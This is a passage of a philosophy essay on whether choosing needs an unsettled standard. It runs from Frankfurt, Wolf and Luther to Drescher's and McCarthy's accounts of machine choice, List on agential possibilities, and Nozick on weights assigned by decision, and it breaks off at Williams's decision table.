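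Leibniz's other answer is better. He argued that motives are the mind's own dispositions to act, not weights that push it from outside, so an agent who followed a weaker motive over a stronger one would be acting against itself. He called being free to act in the best way, with nothing to hinder it, "the most perfect liberty". Anselm had likewise thought that a will that cannot lose its rightness is freer than one that can. If Leibniz is right, then when someone acts on a settled standard, the answer to Clarke's own question about liberty is that the cause of her action is in her, because the standard is hers.

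### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Leibniz assumed that some things really are best. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, makes a similar case without that assumption. He thinks that things are important to a person only because of what she cares about, and that she can't help caring about some things. He calls the resulting limits on what she can bring herself to do *volitional necessities*. For example, a mother may be tempted to abandon her child and physically able to, yet find that she cannot go through with it.

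An addict may also be unable to resist his craving, but he gives in to it against his will, whereas the mother wholeheartedly endorses her love. Frankfurt thinks constraints like hers define what a person most essentially is, so in keeping her child she acts on a power that is her own. He thinks someone who acts on the desire she wants to act on, without inner conflict, has "as much freedom as it is possible for us even to conceive".

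David Hume wrote that reason does not forbid a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Frankfurt imagines a man who carefully weighs these two outcomes and decides against destroying the world. Frankfurt thinks something is wrong with this man, even though he reaches the right answer, because he treated the matter as an open question. On this view, leaving more options open doesn't make a person more rational or more fully an agent.

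Frankfurt also has an argument that people need fixed cares before they can decide what else to care about:

1. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference.
2. So to judge whether a thing is important, a person must already be able to tell which differences are important.
3. Further judgements of importance only raise the same question again, so the series has to end in something else.
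4. It can end only in what she does in fact care about.

Someone who set aside everything she cares about to choose her cares impartially would therefore be unable to begin. Charles Taylor makes a related point about choosing basic values without any standard in his criticism of Sartre's example of the student.

A defender of objective value would reject the fourth step. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a person needs some fixed cares, not that those cares must rank every pair of options. The mother's love rules out abandoning her child but may not settle which school he should go to. Frankfurt allows in a note that a person may have conflicts within herself she cannot resolve.

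*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes even the need for fixed cares. Frankfurt argues that without them a person's decisions would be arbitrary and her will too empty to be autonomous. The essay replies that his argument depends on psychological claims about how freedom to do otherwise affects people. It defends the view that people who have that freedom can still form their cares autonomously. A care can also be stable enough to guide someone for years even though she could give it up.

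### Credit without alternatives

In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf argues that the freedom needed for responsibility is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, describe her main example, in which a woman sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him without consciously deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stayed on the beach. Wolf thinks the woman still deserves praise.

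Wolf thinks bad actions are different. If a deprived childhood or kleptomania leaves someone unable to do the right thing for the right reasons, we should not blame them for what they do. Responsibility is therefore asymmetrical on her view, since a person needs to have been able to do otherwise to deserve blame but not to deserve credit. She also asks why anyone would want the further power to act against all their reasons, which would be a power to choose on no basis even when a good one was available.

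Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry because they think people can also be to blame for acts they could not have avoided. In their example, which follows the pattern of Frankfurt's case of Black and Jones, Joe pushes a child off a pier for his own perverse reasons. A device hidden in his brain would have forced him to do it if he had wavered, but he never wavers, and he seems fully to blame. This is a good objection to Wolf's claim about blame, but it does not affect her claim that people can deserve credit for good acts they could not have avoided, which Fischer and Ravizza accept.

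Martin Luther is better evidence about choosing than the rescuer, who didn't deliberate. Someone could say that she deserves credit for acting well without having chosen to. In 1521 the imperial assembly at Worms told Luther to take back what he had written. He asked for a day to think about it and then refused. According to tradition, he said, "Here I stand. I can do no other."

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett points out that Luther was taking full responsibility, not making an excuse, and that people would not withhold praise or blame even if his conscience really did make it impossible for him to recant. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* notes that we don't regard such an inability as a deficiency and that it even seems to give the decision more weight.

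Luther's case is closer to a choice whose outcome his values had settled than to a religious conversion, though comparing it to conversion could make one doubt that he was choosing. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit observes that converts typically feel compelled, see no other way, and do not think of themselves as deciding between live alternatives. She excludes conversion from the study of decisions because causes and motives explain it better than reasons do. Luther, however, gave his reasons and had considered the alternative.

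Wolf holds that reason constrains a person's values without fixing them completely, so several options may be right, and responsible people don't always have a standard that singles out one action. Her argument shows that someone with a decisive standard can still deserve credit, but it doesn't show that choosing requires such a standard.

### Deliberating about what to value

The demand for a standard that favours one option is hard to meet when the standard itself is in question. Suppose Vera asks whether she should care more about treating animals or about understanding disease. If choosing requires a standard that favours one answer, she needs a further standard to choose between them. If she chose that standard too, she needed another one to choose it. The series ends either in a standard she simply has or in one she picked without a standard, and in neither case did she choose her most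 basic values.

This matters most in the decisions Ullmann-Margalit calls *opting*. A person opts when she knowingly makes a choice that will change her beliefs and values and that is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse. She keeps thinking about the option she turned down and may judge her life against it. Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and someone gifted enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician.

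To explain a choice as rational, we normally show that it was the best way to satisfy the person's desires, given her beliefs. But opting changes those desires. The future pianist may rank the two careers one way before she decides and another way ten years later, and both rankings may be complete. Ullmann-Margalit thinks the usual concept of rational decision is inadequate for such cases.

The view also does not easily explain why some decisions are agonising. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that if the aim is to maximise some value, a choice can be difficult only because the best option is hard to calculate. That does not seem to be why Sartre's student found his choice difficult.

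Frankfurt would accept that people don't choose their most basic values. He thinks that people don't come to love things by reasoning, and Aristotle had said that we deliberate about means, not ends. But Frankfurt still leaves people plenty to think about. Someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind may notice that pursuing one gets in the way of the other. As she learns more about what each involves, she will often see which she cares about more. She may also have been wrong about herself, since people's motives are hard to make out. Once she has learned all she can about herself and the things she loves, Frankfurt says, there is "nothing else to get right".

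Defenders of settled standards can also use Leibniz's letter to Coste to answer Buchanan, who thought that people who set out to become someone different could not have a fixed utility function. Leibniz thought that we can't alter our present will, but that we have great power over our future volitions because we can decide what to pay attention to and which habits of thought to develop. A student can therefore use the values she has now to decide which values to acquire.

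These replies work for someone who discovers that she cares less about money than she thought. They don't help Vera if she knows everything about both jobs and still cares about each in a way that leaves them unranked. Frankfurt suggests that a person with an irreducible inner conflict must either cut herself off from part of herself or live with the turmoil. Chang thinks that Vera could commit to one job and so give herself a further reason to take it. A defender of the present view must say that any such commitment is itself a pick, which is hard to believe if Vera can explain what she is committing to and why it matters to her.

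### A standard that someone else installs

Imagine a neuroscientist alters Vera's brain while she sleeps, and she wakes with a wholehearted devotion to research. She now clearly ranks the university first and could not bring herself to turn it down. By Frankfurt's tests, she is free and fully herself when she accepts, but many people would say the neuroscientist made the choice for her.

Frankfurt's account of responsibility implies that it doesn't matter where Vera's devotion came from. He holds that people can be responsible for their characters even if they did not help to produce them. A person takes responsibility for her attitudes by identifying with them, and what counts is how she manages herself now, "not the story of how we came to be" in that situation. He thinks free will consists in an inner harmony that causes outside a person's control, or even blind chance, could produce.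 Nobody designs her life from scratch, and Vera did not choose the upbringing that first made her love animals.

This is consistent, but the neuroscientist could meet Frankfurt's condition by making Vera identify with her new devotion as well as feel it. Wolf objects to views like Frankfurt's on similar grounds. As Fischer and Ravizza explain, Wolf thinks that psychological conditioning or a deprived childhood can leave people with values that they fully accept but do not deserve praise or blame for acting on. Her test is whether the person can still recognise good reasons and act on them. Vera passes if she would leave the laboratory when her mother fell ill, but someone whom the neuroscientist had made unable to see why cruelty is wrong would fail.

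Fischer and Ravizza describe another case, in which a woman called Maxine has put a device in Martha's brain and uses it to make her rescue a drowning child. Martha does the right thing, but presumably she deserves no credit. Wolf can reply that Martha isn't acting for the right reasons, because the device produces her decision whatever her values are. In Vera's case, the neuroscientist changes her values and then leaves her alone, so what she does next depends on those values and on what she learns about the jobs.

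The philosopher T. M. Scanlon mentions a further possibility. Whether a desire is truly a person's own may depend on how it fits with the way she lives and the other things she wants, and not on whether she freely adopted it. On the first morning after it was implanted, Vera's devotion to research would have little to do with her friendships, memories and habits. After ten years in the laboratory, it might be as much a part of her as anything else. This explains why the implanted desire seems alien at first, though a sufficiently thorough neuroscientist could alter her other desires to match it.

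These replies mostly concern whether Vera is free or responsible. She may still choose, since she compares the jobs and takes the one she ranks higher, as she did when the creditor threatened her family. Someone who thinks she doesn't choose cannot attribute this to her having a settled standard. The neuroscientist could instead have erased her old ranking and left her torn between the two jobs. Her standard would then have been unsettled, but he would still have produced it.

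## The case that choosing is comparing options, by machine or person

After the neuroscientist alters her values, Vera still compares the jobs and acts on the comparison. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that choosing is nothing more than this. In their view, an agent chooses when it represents several actions, predicts the result of each, and acts on the comparison. It can do so with a fixed objective, in a deterministic world, and without being a person.

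### Drescher's choice machines

In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the AI researcher Gary Drescher imagines a computer program that simulates a small world with an agent in it. The program specifies how this world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so only one history is possible. The agent has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. Its preferences give the fruit a positive utility and the fall a negative one, so it moves right.

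Drescher thinks that people do more or less the same thing when they choose for the sake of their goals. He calls choice "a particular kind of computation", which selects an action according to how desirable things would be if the agent took it. He argues that an agent can really be choosing even if the outcome was fixed in advance, just as a machine adding up a list of numbers is really adding even though only one total was ever possible. The comparison also answers Buchanan's remark about the computer, because a machine is still adding even if another machine could do the sum for it.

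In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2002) reports that Drescher contrasts choice machines with machines that follow "situation-action laws", which map the features of a situation directly to an action. Suppose a second agent in the same spot has a single rule, to move towards any fruit it detects. It also moves right. Now suppose the fruit is on the far side of the cliff, and that the fruit has a utility of 10, the fall −100 and bare ground 0. The choice machine predicts that going towards the fruit would end in a fall, compares −100 with 0, and goes the other way, while the rule-follower walks off the cliff.

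A designer could add a rule about cliffs, and another for each new danger, until the rule-follower did as well as the choice machine. But the rule-follower would still never consider an action it didn't take, whereas the choice machine avoids falling partly because it considers falling.

Drescher accepts an odd consequence of his view, that he has a choice about the remote past even though he can't change or cause it. If determinism is true, the state of the universe a billion years ago, together with the laws of physics, implied either that his right hand would be up now or that it wouldn't. If he raises his hand, the ancient state was one that implied he would, and if he keeps it down, it was one that implied he wouldn't. He thinks he has exactly as much choice about which kind of state it was as he has about his hand. He would therefore reject van Inwagen's premise that no one has any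 choice about the remote past.

An incompatibilist will object that this sense of "having a choice" is too weak. Drescher admits that he has no convincing theory of what would be true if an agent acted differently. But his basic account doesn't depend on the example, because the agent by the cliff only needs to predict the ordinary effects of its movements.

### Listing the actions, then selecting one

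McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed a similar account in mathematical logic. He divides the mechanism that produces an action into two stages. The first works out which actions are possible and what would result from each. The second selects the action whose result the agent prefers:

Choose(agent, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s); otherwise a₂

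Here s is the agent's situation, and Result(a₁, s) is the situation that would follow if the agent took action a₁. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The first stage lists both results without implying which will occur, so on its own it is a nondeterministic theory. The second stage adds John's preference, and together they imply that he takes the $2 million. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can observe themselves at the point where they have identified the options.

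McCarthy calls this "simple deterministic free will". He leaves out praise, blame and any awareness of being free, so his subject is close to choice alone. John's standard of value is completely settled, so by Buchanan's reasoning he should have nothing to choose. For McCarthy, John may be about the simplest possible agent with free will.

McCarthy's agent compares rough sketches of results, not complete states of the world. It needs only the outcomes it can represent, so it doesn't have to list everything that might follow from a decision, which Shackle had worried nobody could do. The agent does need time to work out those outcomes, and Blum and Blum (2022), two theoretical computer scientists, base their account of free will for a robot in a deterministic world on this need. Until the robot finishes computing, its choice is still open as far as it knows.

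If John preferred neither result, the formula's "otherwise" clause would have him do a₂, whether the results were equally good or he couldn't rank them, as Vera can't rank the practice and the university. His action would then depend on the order in which someone happened to list the two options. McCarthy says that a substantial theory of preference is beyond the scope of his article, and a designer could replace "otherwise" with a more sophisticated rule. But as it stands, his agent can only pick between unranked options and has no way of resolving a hard choice.

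In another respect, the account is stricter than ordinary speech. McCarthy does not count a reaction as an exercise of free will if the agent doesn't compare consequences first. Blinking to protect an eye doesn't count, but deciding whether to walk through bushes after weighing the risk of being hit in the eye does. He adds that people often practise an action to remove deliberate choice from it. If Sugden now orders coffee without considering Coke, he isn't choosing by this test, and neither is someone who answers the phone as soon as it rings. This seems too strict for the coffee, since Sugden would say he chose it. A defender could reply that he compared the drinks years ago and has acted on the result ever since.

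### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy also thinks that a deterministic agent really can do things that it is certain not to do. His motto in an earlier paper (McCarthy 2000) is "I can, but I won't", a remark his daughter Sarah made at age four. He explains the idea using a system of simple devices that send one another signals.

Imagine three devices, each with a number as its state that starts at zero. At every step, the second device adds to its own number whatever the first sends it, plus twice whatever the third sends it. The first device sends a 2 at the start and a 1 at every later step, and the third always sends 0. The second device's number therefore goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, and so on, without ever reaching 1.

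McCarthy tests what a device *can* do by disconnecting its outgoing signals and letting someone outside the system supply them instead. The device can bring about a result if some sequence of signals from its position would produce it. The first device can put the second in state 1 by sending a 1 at the start, but it won't. The third device can't do this, because the first device sends a 2, which takes the second past 1 whatever the third sends, and the numbers never go down.

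What an agent can do, on this definition, depends on its place in the world and not on what goes on inside it. McCarthy thinks this is roughly the notion that a reasoning machine needs. While it is deliberating, it has not yet computed what it will do, so it should treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. (A machine that could work out its own decision beforehand would raise further puzzles.)

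When McCarthy applies the definition to people, what a man can do depends on what McCarthy replaces. If he replaces the movements of the man's joints, the man can jump over a building, since some sequence of movements would carry him over. If he replaces the nerve signals to the muscles, the man can't jump over the building but can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. If he replaces only the man's decisions, the man can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks that people use all these senses of "can". An even narrower sense, in which someone can do only what he actually does, would be superfluous.

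McCarthy's definition of "can" explains how an agent can compare options truthfully under determinism. When Drescher's agent considers moving left, it is right that it can, because a signal to move left would take it over the edge. But the definition also covers things that don't choose. McCarthy's first device compares nothing, yet it "can" do something that it won't do. So comparing options, rather than the ability to do otherwise in this sense, must be what makes an agent a chooser.

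The definition also credits people with abilities that they may seem to lack. If an obsession prevents a man from even trying to leave his house, a signal to his legs would still take him through the door, so by the definition he can leave. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), the philosopher Christian List raises a similar case against the theory that a person can do whatever she would succeed in doing if she tried. McCarthy could draw the boundary between the man and his situation further in, so that the obsession counts as part of the situation, but he gives no rule for how far in to draw it.

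### Several possible actions and one physical future

List argues for the stronger claim that more than one action can be possible for an agent even in a deterministic world, and that this possibility doesn't depend on the condition "if she tried".

Two complete physical histories of the world, A and B, could differ until Monday night only in the positions of some molecules in Vera's brain, without any difference in what she believes, wants or intends. On Tuesday she accepts the practice in A and the university in B. Both histories obey deterministic laws, because each follows from its own past. But a description of Monday in terms of Vera's beliefs, desires and surroundings would be the same for both histories and consistent with either decision. Both decisions are therefore possible for her as an agent, although her exact physical state allows only one.

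List's model groups together physical states that realise the same state of the agent. The agent's histories can therefore branch even when the underlying physical histories never do.

List thinks psychology supplies the right level of description, because the best explanations of human behaviour refer to beliefs, desires and options. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, she wants to know what he could have done given his capacities as an agent, not given the position of every particle. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), List applies this to Helen Steward's argument that agents settle matters which were previously open, and that determinism would leave nothing to settle. He accepts the first claim but rejects the second. His example is whether he has coffee or tea for breakfast, which can be open even if he has always preferred coffee.

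*Compatibilist Libertarianism*, a critique of List, argues that physical determinism still threatens alternatives at the level of agency. If history A is the real one, the positions of the molecules on Monday night already determined that Vera would accept the practice. A critic may doubt that leaving out this fact reveals an ability she has, since it could just make the description of her less complete. List replies that beliefs and desires don't appear in fundamental physics either, and few people conclude that they are unreal. This defends his notion of possibility well, but a critic can accept the notion as legitimate and still deny that it is the one that matters for freedom. Drescher and McCarthy don't have to take sides, because Vera compares the jobs either way.

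List's argument also applies less well to fixed objectives than it may seem to. He concedes that a person would not have free will in his sense if psychology itself were deterministic, so that her mental states left only one action possible. He doubts that human psychology is like this, partly because people sometimes act against their own preferences. On his reading, Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions. If a machine always maximises a complete utility function, however, only one action is consistent with its beliefs, its utilities and its rule for combining them, unless two options tie. This is true even in a description that omits its circuits, so no other action seems possible for the machine by List's definition.

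In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List argues instead that anyone who explains an AI system's behaviour by its goals must assume that it had several options. Someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop makes this assumption. The machine that always maximises meets this condition, since the explanation would mention the options it rejected. But Drescher and McCarthy already require that the machine evaluate a list of options, and such a list doesn't show that the machine's history could have branched.

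### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, thought that machines could decide but not choose. The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which summarises his 1976 book of the same title, describes deciding as a computational activity that someone can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) describes the contrast as one between a computer's calculation and a human's moral choice.

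In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats a statement from his book that he could see no way to limit how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer must acquire its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. One of his examples was psychotherapy, where he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects if a machine treated them.

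McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The comparison is weak, because they still have human bodies and grow up among people who care for them. McCarthy also thought that when a program gives wrong answers because someone gave it wrong assumptions, the assumptions are at fault, not rationality. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, wrote that he placed no limit on how well people might eventually understand human beings and put that understanding into a program, though he did not think the problem was ready to be worked on.

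These replies concern what computers could come to understand and don't discuss the words "deciding" and "choosing". But McCarthy's two-stage account implies that a person who judges and a program that calculates are both comparing results. An emotion can affect the comparison by changing how much a result matters. If Vera's mother has just died, Vera may care more about living near her family and so rank the jobs differently.

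If "judgment" means whatever people do that nobody can program, Weizenbaum's distinction only restates his conclusion that computers can't choose. The distinction is more informative if judgment means working out which considerations should count and how much. The engineers who set a self-driving car's weights for safety and comfort had to work this out, while the car only applies the weights. On this reading, though, Weizenbaum's view is close to Buchanan's and has the same difficulty with easy cases.

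The distinction is more useful as a claim about who ought to make certain choices. Weizenbaum held that computers should not do certain tasks, even if they can do them well. Suppose a program compares possible prison sentences and selects the one that best serves its objective. A court could agree that the program has chosen a sentence and still refuse to impose it, because the defendant is owed a judgment from someone who understands what prison is like for a human being. McCarthy's account of choosing gives no reason to accept or reject Weizenbaum's claim.

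### Thermostats and chess programs

If a machine can choose by comparing options, then almost any machine that responds to its surroundings may seem able to choose. A sceptic in Why Evolution Is True's *A reader asks a question about free will* (2013) argues that anyone who thinks free will is compatible with determinism may have to grant it to computers, robots and perhaps thermostats. Otherwise, free will must begin somewhere on a continuum of "response devices", and the sceptic thinks any starting point would be arbitrary.

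For choosing, at least, Drescher and McCarthy can draw a line that isn't arbitrary. When a room falls below 20 degrees, an ordinary thermostat closes a switch and the heating comes on. Nothing in it represents what the room would be like in an hour if the heating stayed off, so it is a situation-action machine and doesn't choose. A typical chess program does choose, because it generates the available moves, scores each one and plays the move with the highest score. McCarthy credits it with only a minimal kind of free will, because it usually compares only the scores. A human player compares the consequences in detail and also thinks about the set of moves as a whole, for instance when she notices that her position is cramped.

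McCarthy compares two tic-tac-toe programs that always make the same moves. One looks ahead at the consequences of its options, while the other looks up each position in a table that lists the move to make. He says only the first has simple free will. This distinction doesn't depend on how complicated a machine is or how well it performs. Ken Thompson built chess programs of the second kind for endgames with five or fewer pieces, but a table for the whole game would be far too large.

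Two programs can behave identically and still differ in whether they choose. A critic could find this strange, but the same is true of sums. A student who copies 391 from the back of the book hasn't calculated 17 × 23, even though the answer matches that of a student who worked it out. Thompson's tables came from earlier computations that worked backwards from finished positions, so his programs use the results of comparisons they don't make themselves.

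In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List denies free will to the chess computer as well as the thermostat. He thinks we should credit a system with free will only if it is better explained as an agent that makes choices than in some other way. He points out that we can also describe a chess computer as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning options or goals.

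This test is reasonable for the thermostat, because its switch explains everything it does, but less convincing for chess. If nobody can write out the table for a full game, the only practical way to state the rule is to say that the program plays the move its objective ranks highest. List concedes in a note that someone who needs the objective to define the rule may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. He also allows that an AI system could have free will if it were too complex to explain in other terms, and a strong chess program seems to meet this condition.

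By McCarthy's test, a heating controller can choose. Suppose it predicts that warming the house now would cost £2 and make it comfortable by six, while waiting an hour would cost £1.50 and leave it slightly cold. If it scores both results and starts the heating, it has chosen, even though an ordinary thermostat might have come on at the same moment. Many people will resist this conclusion, but it doesn't imply that the controller is conscious or that anyone has to praise or blame it. Someone who still denies that it chooses has to say what else choosing requires. Citing determinism or a fixed objective isn't enough without a reason why either would prevent the controller from choosing.

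It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system compares consequences. McCarthy doubted that most animals do, and proposed an experiment with apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, and a prize falls from a shelf and bounces off six baffles to either that ape or a rival. Before each trial, the experimenter randomly sets the baffles to one of 64 arrangements. If an ape practised on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that it could predict the bounces. The ape might instead have found a shortcut, so success would be good evidence but not proof. An engineer can check whether a chess program compares consequences by reading its code. This is much harder with a language model, because nobody wrote its internal steps.

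## Whether a standard can be settled by reasoning or by decision

When McCarthy's agent prefers neither of two results, it does whatever its formula lists second. Many people think they can do better. When they can't rank two careers, they try to work out what should matter more to them, and sometimes seem to succeed. According to one argument, however, nobody can settle such a question on the basis of reasons.

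Suppose Vera asks whether treating animals or understanding disease should count for more when she compares the practice with the university. She might appeal to a further principle, such as that she should prevent as much suffering as possible. If that principle and the facts imply an answer, the principle had already settled the question, and she only had to work out the answer. If she has no such principle, nothing supports one answer over the other, and settling the question looks as arbitrary as taking one of two identical cans of soup.

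She can question the principle too. She may accept it because she thinks people who are suffering now should come first, but that is another principle. Like any series of standards for choosing standards, this one ends either in a principle she simply has or in one she adopts for no reason.

Some philosophers think a person can reason about her ends without deducing them from a higher principle. Others think she can settle her ends by decision. Either way, we should ask whether she could get them wrong, because otherwise it is hard to see how she differs from someone who picks arbitrarily. We should also ask whether the ends she settles on are her own, and whether an agent could do the same by following a fixed higher-order rule, meaning a rule for revising its values that the agent cannot revise.

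### Reasoning about ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denies that we deliberate about ends. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and considers how to reach it. Aristotle therefore describes choice as a deliberate desire for things in our own power, and says that it concerns "what brings about ends".

Aristotle did not go as far as modern instrumentalism, though his position can sound similar. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige, 2001) defines that doctrine as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. On Wiggins's reading in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), Aristotle holds that a bad man's choices reveal that he has misunderstood the end, and that we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than thinking it good because we wish for it.

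Aurel Kolnai took the opposite position in his essay "Deliberation Is of Ends". According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, Metapsychology's review of an anthology that includes the essay, lists Kolnai and Wiggins among several philosophers who object to treating the end as fixed, because that leaves no room for modifying or abandoning it.

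Aristotle's example of the doctor helps to show why they object. If she can prolong a dying patient's life or relieve his pain, but not both, she has to think about what would now count as healing him. Kolnai's claim still seems too strong. Someone who works out which train will get her to an interview by nine is reasoning about what to do without reconsidering whether to go.

Wiggins takes a position between the two. He points out that Aristotle's expression for what we deliberate about, "toward the end", can mean something that causes a specific and settled end, as a drug relieves pain. It can also mean a constituent of the end, whose existence partly or wholly realises it. For example, practising is a means to playing a sonata well, while playing the slow movement well is a constituent. To find the constituents of a vague end, a person has to specify what the end is. Wiggins thinks Aristotle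 saw this as an intellectual problem that calls for practical wisdom, although some scholars doubt that Aristotle would have called it deliberation.

In a book, Henry Richardson (1994) developed this idea into a theory of how people can determine their ends rationally. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, had already applied it to ends that people value solely for their own sake. He asked how someone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily when her other ends bear on it and may conflict. Roughly, his answer is that a good specification fits well with the rest of what she cares about.

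Vera's wish for a good career is too vague to rank the practice and the university. She first takes it to mean work that spares animals as much suffering as possible. But a conscientious slaughterhouse inspector may prevent more suffering than a city vet, and Vera is sure that the slaughterhouse comes last. Either she is wrong about the slaughterhouse or this isn't what she wants from a career. She remembers that her best days as a student were when a sick animal went home well. So she decides that a good career is one in which she can see animals recover because of something she did. This explains why she puts the slaughterhouse last. It also favours the practice over a laboratory where she would rarely see an animal get better.

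Vera couldn't have deduced this from the idea of a good career. Working at the practice would be part of having a good career, not just a means to it. She could also be wrong, and might realise after a year that she had mostly enjoyed the owners' gratitude. Fehige's account of caring gives one explanation of such mistakes. Roughly, something is dear to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her, and Vera may misjudge what would please her. The new end is also her own in a straightforward sense, since she reached it from things she already cared about.

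But an agent with a fixed rule could do the same. If exactly one specification fits best with everything else Vera cares about, then her other ends and the facts about her already implied it, so her standard was settled before she began, though she didn't know it. A program given a full description of those ends and facts, and a rule to adopt whatever fits best, would get the same result.

Two specifications may also fit equally well. Suppose Vera remembers, just as fondly, the week she worked out why a farmer's calves kept dying. The specification "a career spent finding out why animals fall ill" would fit that memory, also put the slaughterhouse last, and favour the university. If nothing else she cares about favours either specification, she has narrowed the question but not answered it.

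The dilemma doesn't depend on being able to calculate fit like a score. A follower of Aristotle might object that nobody can, and that a wise person sees what her situation requires in a way no rule captures. That may be true, but even without a rule for weighing them, the considerations Vera can see either support one specification more than the other or they don't.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a person's values already determined the answer. Someone who discovers what she has wanted for years has learned something important, and may organise the rest of her life around it. But the distinction matters to someone like Buchanan, who thinks a real choice must settle something the person's values had left open.

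### Working toward values one does not yet grasp

Richardson's method starts from what a person cares about now, whereas the philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the process of working toward values one does not yet grasp. Buchanan's example of learning to appreciate music fits this. A beginner who finds string quartets dull may suspect that she is missing something, though she can't say what. She goes to concerts anyway, compares her reactions with those of people who hear more than she does, and gradually changes her mind about what is worth listening for.

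To revise her values for a reason, the listener seems to need only enough understanding to take the next step, and each step improves her understanding. The regress assumed that she first needed a standard that implied the answer. She can also be mistaken, since she may find after two years that she only wanted to impress her friends. Because the listener worked for her new taste, it is more clearly her own than the devotion to research that the neuroscientist gave Vera overnight.

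Something still has to make the new values an improvement. We can't use her old standard to show that they are, because it gave quartets almost no value. If her new standard is enough, any change that leaves a person satisfied with her values counts as an improvement, including the neuroscientist's. A better answer is that the quartets were worth listening to all along and she learned to hear why. But then she had reason to value them before she knew it, and only her preferences were unsettled. If there was nothing to learn, she slowly acquired one of many tastes she might have acquired.

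Aspiration therefore explains how a person's preferences can change for reasons, but not how she could settle a question that those reasons leave open. An agent following a fixed rule could also go through much of the process. For example, its rule might be to spend a year on whatever is loved by the people it most admires, and to continue only if it notices more at the end than at the beginning. The agent's later preferences would depend on what it found, but the rule would stay the same.

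### Weights that come from the decision

Robert Nozick considered whether a person can settle the question just by deciding. Harvard University's *Meeting 7* (2019), a class handout on his book *Philosophical Explanations*, describes the proposal. On this proposal, the reasons for and against each act do not come with precise weights, and at least sometimes a person assigns the weights as she decides. It isn't up to her whether a consideration counts as a reason at all. The weights she assigns are not exact quantities, but they are definite enough to give some options more support than others.

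These weights then set a precedent. If Vera accepts the university post because she wants to understand disease, she gives that reason more weight than the reasons for the practice. When another practice makes her a similar offer next spring, she should weigh the reasons as she did before. (Chang's commitments, by contrast, add a new reason to those a person already has.)

Like Kane, Nozick wanted these decisions to be free in a way that determinism would rule out. Vera's reasons for the university cause her to accept it, but if she had decided on the practice, her reasons for the practice would have caused that decision. Nozick denied that the decision is random, because neither act has a fixed probability. This doesn't help much, since a person doesn't gain control over an event just because it has no definite odds.

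He also replied to the charge that the weights are arbitrary. A decision may be what he called *self-subsuming*, meaning that the weights it assigns fix a general principle that requires both the act and the assigning of those weights. Suppose that in deciding for the university, Vera adopts the principle of favouring whatever will teach her more. She can apply this principle to the weights themselves. Giving research more weight will teach her more than giving it less, so the principle supports the decision that created it.

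But she could have adopted the principle of favouring whatever does the most good this week, and used it in the same way to justify giving more weight to the practice. The handout from Harvard University raises the problem of such conflicting decisions. Since each decision supports itself, that support can't help Vera choose between them. Nozick eventually rejected the proposal because he doubted that being self-subsuming was enough to make a decision neither arbitrary nor random.

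According to the handout, Nozick's theory also faces a regress. Suppose Vera's acceptance of certain reasons as weightier causes her to act. If nothing causes that acceptance, the theory relies on an uncaused cause. If something does, Nozick has to explain how the acceptance can also be free, and he may need further reasons for her weighting, and then reasons for weighting those.

On Nozick's proposal, Vera could err by giving weight to something that is not a reason, or by ignoring her own precedent. But she could not get the relative weights wrong the first time, because the reasons had no relative weights until she assigned them. The weights are her own in the sense that nobody else assigned them. An agent with a fixed rule could follow precedents as faithfully as she does. But if the rule also determined which weights it assigned, the agent would only be applying the rule. Nozick thought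 people do something more, but he did not find an account of it that satisfied him.

### Choosing capriciously and keeping to it

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, accepts that some decisions are arbitrary and asks how a rational person should make them. In his main example, Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. He is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that there is no fact of the matter about whether he is Omega, the person who comes out. A broker offers him an investment that costs perhaps $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. If Alpha refuses, he will spend the money on a party. Williams gives the outcomes these utilities:

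| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

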